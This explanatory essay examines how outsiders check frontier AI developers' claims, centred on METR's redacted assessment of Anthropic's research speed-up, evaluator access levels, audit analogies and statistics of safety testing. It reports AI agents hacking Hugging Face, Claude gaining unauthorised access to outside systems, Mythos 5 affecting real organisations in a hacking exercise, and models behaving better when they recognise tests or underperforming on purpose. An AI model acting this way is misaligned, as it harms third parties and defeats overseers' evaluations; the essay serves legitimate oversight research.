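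Some evidence does become public. An unreleased version of Claude produced a checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof shows that Anthropic has a system exceptionally good at mathematics, but it isn't evidence about whether Anthropic can control that system.

Outsiders usually have only the developer's description. In August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data but which it had no plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as seeing a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. According to Mills, some people now see keeping frontier models inside the companies as a solution. That might be safer, but outsiders could then no longer test the strongest models,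 even after a delay.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have real reasons to withhold evidence. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment, it said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason should carry weight with anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast, because other developers could follow a detailed account of how to speed up research with agents. OpenAI's stated reasons are security and proprietary information. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* correctly notes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so for now a company's own evidence is often the only evidence available.

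Secrets that would help competitors are also worth money, so a company protecting its profits would redact much the same passages as one protecting the public. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible, which seems too strong for the technical details. But the argument for secrecy doesn't extend to the number of tasks behind a percentage, the share with uncertain outcomes, the exact survey questions or the number of people who answered them, since none of these would help a rival much.

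### What keeps a self-report honest

Outside groups grade companies on how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers out of 100. The average was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, grades safety practices more broadly. In its Summer 2026 index, Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI a C, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. These grades can embarrass a company into publishing more. But a developer earns points on a transparency index for disclosing a number whether or not it is right, so it could score well with a detailed but misleading report.

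Rivalry between developers may make their claims easier to check. After OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, Anthropic responded by publishing its own. Kaplan (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers rarely share such data. The records are still self-reported, and they leave out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows pretraining. But readers can at least compare two companies that publish the same measure, and a company that stops publishing it will attract questions.

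Lying can also be illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law probably wouldn't cover an inflated figure for research productivity.

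Securities law covers a wider range of misleading statements. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Investors who bought them can sue the company over a material false statement in its offering documents without proving intent to deceive. For later statements, they must show that the company knew they were false or was reckless about their truth. The rules also cover accurate statements that mislead because of what they omit, as selective reporting does. But courts tend to dismiss vague praise as sales talk, so a company takes less legal risk by calling its model "remarkable" than by publishing a precise success rate. That could discourage companies from publishing the numbers outsiders need. Shareholders also sue over lost money, and a misleading safety claim may never affect the share price.

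Employees are the most likely to notice a misleading report. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Their posts are evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but contain no test results that anyone could check. SB 53 protects some employees who report a serious public danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It wouldn't protect someone who told a reporter that a productivity chart was misleading.

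The power to demand documents is the strongest tool for checking a developer's claims. California began investigating OpenAI in September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and served a subpoena on the 30th. It sued in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents of lost control but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. If that is accurate, the investigation tripled the number of known incidents within a few weeks.

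That is one side's account, and the two numbers may be based on different ways of counting incidents. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had been transparent and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the case goes ahead, the state can use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, to demand internal records and question employees under oath. Much of that evidence could stay under seal, and a settlement could end the process before the public sees any of it.

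The possible fine is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 100 violations would cost each of them $250,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person who received a misleading statement. Counted that way, a false assurance to a million Californians would cost $2.5 billion.

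## Outside evaluators who work under agreement with the developer

A court can order a frontier developer to hand over records in a lawsuit, but outsiders more often get access by agreement. The developer lets a small team see nonpublic models or data, and the team publishes its findings, except for anything the developer has the right to remove.

### How a review runs

The developer and the evaluators first agree on what the evaluators may see, for how long, and who decides what they can publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, these terms are usually set in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

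The evaluator then has to keep the developer's secrets. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Information could still leak. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one and probed METR's systems in the other. METR believes they got nothing sensitive either time.

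The time developers allow for testing varies. In 2025 the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

In some reviews, the evaluators run no tests and instead read the developer's risk report and supporting documents to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. When METR updated its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it tried to mark where it had relied on non-public evidence, but it didn't examine whether Anthropic had good reason to leave that evidence out.

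Developers can usually remove confidential material before an outside evaluation is published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies might deliberately cause harm. METR tested internal models, read their written reasoning, and gave each company a private report. The companies then chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. METR also told readers that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. This assurance helps readers judge how much the redactions matter, but METR couldn't repeat it when it assessed Anthropic later in the year.

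### What each kind of access allows

"Outside testers had access to the model" can describe very different arrangements. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. Access to the model ranges from sending it questions to retraining it. The table adds what an evaluator still can't determine at each level of access.

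| What the evaluator gets | What it allows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The model on sale | Showing that customers can get the model to do something | Whether a failure comes from the safeguards or from lack of ability |
| A version with fewer safeguards | Estimating the most that an attacker could get if the safeguards failed | Whether better prompts or tools would get more |
| The model's written reasoning | Telling a refusal or a half-hearted attempt from a real failure | Anything the model works out without writing it down |
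| Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each next word | Measuring rare behaviour more precisely | Whether extra training would bring out more ability |
| The weights, with permission to retrain | Training the model to show abilities it would otherwise hide | How the company uses the model |
| Records and interviews | Checking what the company did and found | Whether the records are complete |

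Deeper access matters most for claims that a model *cannot* do something, which include many of the most reassuring statements about new models. A single working cyberattack is enough to show that a model can write one, and the evaluator needs only the output to confirm it. If the model fails, the evaluator has to rule out weak prompts, safeguards, too few attempts and deliberate underperformance, which is hard to do with a week of queries.

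The model's internal numbers help evaluators measure dangerous behaviour that is rare. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 tries on average. An evaluator who can only send queries has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers in 1,000 tries (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the developer also provides the probability of each next word, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the words in the answer and calculate how likely it is from a single query. This requires knowing the answer's exact wording, as in a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't work for tasks like a day-long programming project, which has countless possible solutions.

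Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels:

- AL1 is queries and minimal information. It may be enough for a minor update to an existing model.
- AL2 adds some of the model's internals and substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. It suits a release with significantly greater capabilities.
- AL3 is full access to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it, and comprehensive information. It suits a step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the evaluation's result.

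More access also creates risks for the developer. An evaluator can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and one who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks the way other industries do, with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. That is plausible for model access but less convincing for research methods, because an evaluator who has learned how a company trains its models can't unlearn it.

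### METR at Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that is relative to how fast the work would go without AI.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, which METR could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

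METR was right about this. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it made a close judgment call look like a finding. A reader who saw only that sentence could reasonably have assumed the real figure was 1.3.

METR also investigated the speed-up itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, that worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, and it got more access than it expected.

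METR's team never used the unreleased models. Brinsa reports that it didn't ask to, and worked from records and interviews instead. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, METR therefore had a great deal of information, plenty of time and no special model access. This arrangement was reasonable for studying the pace of research.

#### Where "about twice as fast" comes from

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

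The public part of the argument uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year after October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

The result was 1.9, so a year of recent progress equaled nearly two years at the old pace. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to how much the benchmarks can show.

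A ratio like this depends as much on the old pace as on the new one. For example, using invented numbers, if the index rose by 12 points a year before October 2025 and 23 points a year afterwards, the acceleration is a factor of 1.9. If the earlier models happened to be disappointing and the underlying pace was 16 points a year, the factor is only 1.4. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

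METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would make the doubling partly an illusion.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. A lasting acceleration becomes much more plausible when the recent internal models are included. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

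#### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

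In its August claim, Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR's figure compares the pace of progress now with the pace a year or two ago. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be 2 / 1.2 = 1.7 times as fast as without AI. The real figure would be higher, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. So METR's figure doesn't refute "not yet by a factor of 2". The private report is better evidence that the phrase was misleading.

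#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of how quickly the company's training methods were improving, measures of progress at intermediate stages, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

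Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

The chair of a British House of Commons committee also wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the evidence. A week later, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and declined to provide either the full report or the omitted information. White conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

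The risk of helping competitors is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a legislative committee, which could read it in confidence, than from the public. Committees do leak, and Anthropic would have had to trust this one not to. But Anthropic's refusal to share the evidence leaves METR as the only outsider known to have assessed it.

#### The threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a personal post quoted by Mowshowitz that it looked as though the threshold "has already been crossed".

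On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The policy applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected, so Anthropic could declare that it had met the threshold without conceding anything about July. Declaring early is cautious, and the company deserves some credit for it. But it left METR's narrower question unanswered. An evaluator with the right records could test whether Anthropic's models had already sped up its research enough to cross the threshold, but nobody can yet test the company's expectations about models that don't exist.

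### What a reader can check

METR's main findings differ in how much of their support is public:

| Finding | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | Public benchmark scores of released models | Scores and dates of unreleased models |
| Growth in computing power doesn't explain it | Very little | Anthropic's records and METR's reading of them |
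| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | A few remarks from staff | METR's judgement, partly based on redacted evidence |
| No obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration in the next year | Almost nothing | The redacted analysis |

The last finding is the most important for anyone deciding what to do about AI, and it has the least public support. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite the redactions, because AI appears to be helping researchers build better AI faster. That seems safe to accept, since METR's conclusion agrees in direction with what Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves and with the public part of the index. The size of the effect and how long it will last are less certain.

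Readers may have to trust METR's scientific judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying about what it saw. But on hard scientific questions, they should as far as possible be able to read the evidence and form their own view instead of relying on the evaluator's judgement. She thought METR had come close to this in its August report on how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, although it had not published its prompts or code.

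By that standard, the Anthropic assessment fell well short. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. An honest summary is nearly as good as the original evidence when that evidence clearly supports one conclusion. Here it didn't, so another competent team could have seen the same material and arrived at a different number.

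### How independent are the evaluators?

A week after Anthropic's chief executive proposed placing evaluators such as METR permanently inside AI companies, Gyges (2026) published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which argues flatly that it is not. Some of the essay's objections are stronger than others.

The first objection is that METR's staff are too close to the people they evaluate. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. One member of the team for the November assessment had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this conflict and had a colleague without one review that person's work.

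METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis in this assessment. Gyges points out that tokens are the main thing AI companies sell and says that METR's are worth millions of dollars. METR is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in the company. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the research organisation RAND, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof. In August METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. If the RAND grant is included, it makes up about a seventh of that total, which is a real tie but not one that obviously gives funders control of METR.

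The small size of outside evaluators is a limitation that is harder to dispute. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half full-time researchers can answer one well-chosen question in eleven weeks, but that is too few people to monitor a whole company.

The strongest objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR concedes part of this, noting that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an honest evaluator in that position could soften its criticism a little or avoid questions that might lose it access.

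METR's published record is the best evidence that it doesn't only try to please the companies it evaluates. In May it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it said it was plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find so much acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed. METR also suggested that Anthropic's public wording could have told readers more. A wish to please the company wouldn't explain that criticism, even if a rapid speed-up was not entirely bad news for a company about to sell shares.

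Published criticism can't show which questions an evaluator never got to ask. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so Anthropic had nothing to redact. Readers know about the check only because METR mentioned it.

#### New terms in October

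Some of Gyges's complaints have become less serious since September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and uses company equipment and office space.

Anthropic also gave up some control over what outside evaluators publish. It can't veto a publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may also state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much better than those of the November assessment,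 which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. How much better depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories, and the first reports under the new terms will give some indication.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The physical set-up is similar, but the comparison is misleading because a bank examiner's access and powers come from the law, and a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Gyges goes much too far, though, in calling the comparison a malicious lie.

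Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator include expertise and independence. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told reporters that access, evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests all matter. Repeatability is the hardest of these to provide. Another team could repeat a test of a model but not the eleven weeks of interviews at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### Audits of AI and audits of accounts

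Companies already show financial auditors their confidential records, and the public accepts the auditors' opinion without seeing those records. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for frontier AI. Their proposal has influential backing, but several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably get more work if companies adopted it.

They call their four levels of audit AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. They propose AAL-1, the level of the best audits at the time, as the baseline for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term target for the leading developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole instead of one model at a time.

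METR's November assessment probably belongs between the first two levels. It covered a company-wide activity and used more internal data than most reviews, as AAL-2 would require, but nearly all of that data came from Anthropic. METR had nobody outside Anthropic to ask whether the training records were complete, whereas a financial auditor can ask a client's bank to confirm that the money is there.

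Financial auditors also have accounting standards that specify when a company may count a sale as revenue, so two auditors with the same records should get nearly the same figure. No standard defines a twofold acceleration in AI research, so METR had to choose the index, the starting date and the set of models. Some reasonable choices gave 1.1 and others gave 2.9.

METR takes no cash from the companies it reviews, which gives it an advantage over financial auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit and may lose a client if they are too strict. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies. They also call for standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and for a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. With a waiting period, the METR researcher with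 the job offer could not have gone straight to Anthropic.

AI auditing most lacks oversight of the auditors themselves. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also let auditors publish a redacted report while giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. If the Anthropic assessment had worked that way, the public would have seen no more than it did, but someone else with no stake in the result would have reviewed METR's judgement.

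Cotra worries instead that AI isn't ready for audits at all. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that nobody has settled how to measure that risk. In her view, evaluators should act less like auditors checking claims and more like scientists producing new evidence. This seems right for forecasts and claims about what models might do in future, but it applies less to claims about what a company did. For example, an ordinary audit could settle today whether a developer ran the tests it promised.

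### What the law requires

European law comes closest to making outside evaluation compulsory. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign the code commit to having independent outside evaluators assess these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

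The code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators. The only guidance is that this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but their suggestion is not law. A developer could argue that a week of queries was appropriate for a model that others would want to examine for months.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to help, demand access that may include source code, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers are much closer to a bank examiner's than anything METR has. They cover models on the European market, so they are less obviously useful for a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

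In the United States, outside evaluation depends mainly on the developer's consent. In August 2024 the government's AI testing centre signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test major new models before and after release. More recently, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how far third parties were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to involve any.

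Congress could get the evidence without a new law. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that it subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows about the acceleration, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal. Legislators would then have to decide how much to make public, and they would face the same argument about helping competitors that Anthropic made to the House of Commons.

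## Why claims about danger are harder to check than claims about skill

A single success proves that a model has an ability, but repeated failures may only reflect a weak test. Reassuring claims about danger, such as "this model can't carry out a serious cyberattack", are harder to check than claims about skill because they rest on failures, while claims about skill mostly rest on successes. To verify a reassuring claim, a checker has to show that the model failed because it lacks the ability and not because the test was weak.

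Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, and a tester who does it badly will underestimate the danger. For example, models did much better in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises when they had a bigger token budget, so a tester who used the smaller budget would have described the same models as safer.

Testers also run out of tasks that the best models fail. In June METR (2026) tried 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR couldn't set a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This was a reasonable guess, given that the model had misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research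 task, but METR hadn't measured whether the model could automate such projects.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times and sees nothing harmful. If the true rate of harmful behaviour is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03

A record of 100 runs with no harmful results is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 3%. For *n* clean runs, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. At a rate of 3%, a million uses would produce about 30,000 harmful results. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean runs.

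The rule works only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Testing one prompt 100 times gives little information about other prompts. The rule also suits accidents better than attacks. An attacker keeps looking for a prompt that works and then reuses it, rather than picking prompts at random, so a low average rate may give little reassurance.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. If the model behaves better when it notices, the tests no longer resemble real use. In the simplest case, where the model always behaves well in tests it recognises,

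harmful rate in tests = harmful rate in real use × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests, then 100 runs without harmful behaviour are compatible with a harmful rate of up to about 30% in real use, compared with about 3% if it recognises none. If it recognises 97%, the same 100 runs rule out almost no harmful rate.

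In early 2025, models could already tell fairly well whether they were being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

In January 2026, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals that its makers didn't intend. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model wrote so often about possibly being in a test that Apollo didn't consider the results much evidence either way. In March, METR (2026) raised a similar objection to Anthropic's own alignment tests of Opus 4.6.

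Apollo could detect the model's awareness of being tested only when the model put it into words. A model that recognised a test and didn't mention it would look the same as one that hadn't noticed, so the number of such remarks is a lower limit on how often the model recognised a test.

One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for predicting a model's behaviour by simulating its release. According to the notes to *The Perilous State of Frontier AI*, the work used about 1.3 million conversations, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method can measure behaviours as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. This is much better than 100 trials can do, but a behaviour at that rate could still appear 5,000 times a day in a service that sent a billion messages daily.

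Conversely, models can mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Someone could argue that Claude would have behaved better if it had known the targets were real.

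Anthropic did argue something like this in a letter to Congress, which said such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later retreated from that letter, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A separate case makes the explanation look incomplete. The AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the test ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Because the 21% rate comes from one exercise under those conditions, it is not a good estimate for the model on sale.

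### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity parts. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that its tests had missed, and that its safeguards might well stop the harm if it was wrong. One limitation it listed was that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

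Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

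That last doubt matters more than the agreement. If a smoke alarm might not work, its silence is weak evidence that there is no fire. The argument that models are too limited to cause a catastrophe will also stop holding as they improve, and it is already hard to confirm. Mythos 5 was one of the main models in the report, and in June METR had been unable to find the limit of the model's abilities with its tasks. Those tasks covered software and research, so the result doesn't show that Mythos 5 could cause a catastrophe, but does make it harder to say how far it is from being able to.

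Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read the public version carefully would therefore have been too reassured. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

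### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Developers also withhold evidence because publishing it could hurt people. To prove conclusively that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a developer would have to publish the help the model gave. Publishing a working attack on popular software would help criminals as much as it would help people trying to verify the claim.

For software, the problem is often temporary, because an AI developer can publish the details once the software's maker has fixed the flaw. Anthropic didn't have to wait to publish its model's attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, because nobody had deployed HAWK. When a developer does have to wait, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the evidence, which lets outsiders confirm later that the evidence existed and hasn't changed. Neither option helps much in biology, where no update can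 make a dangerous recipe safe.

A checker who sees only the conclusion can't distinguish a rigorous test from a careless one, and a mistake can last longer because fewer people can notice it. For example, Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous material. After disclosing the gap, it raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Readers of the earlier assessment had little chance of catching the error.

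Government evaluators with security clearance can see some of this evidence, but the public then has to trust them as well. Researchers can avoid some of the secrecy by testing harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, though they then have to argue that the stand-ins are similar enough to the real task.

### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used such a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The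 virus they tried to make was a type that laboratories use to carry genes, and it isn't known to cause disease.

On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

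The trial had only nine successes, too few to show whether AI helped or hindered. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have either more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by about three quarters. If AI had doubled the odds, a trial with so few successes would have missed the effect about two times in three. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but its interval also included no effect.

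Elicitation is a problem here too. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A determined group with some expertise might have got more from the same models. The trial came out in February 2026 but tested models available the previous summer, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are now far behind the frontier.

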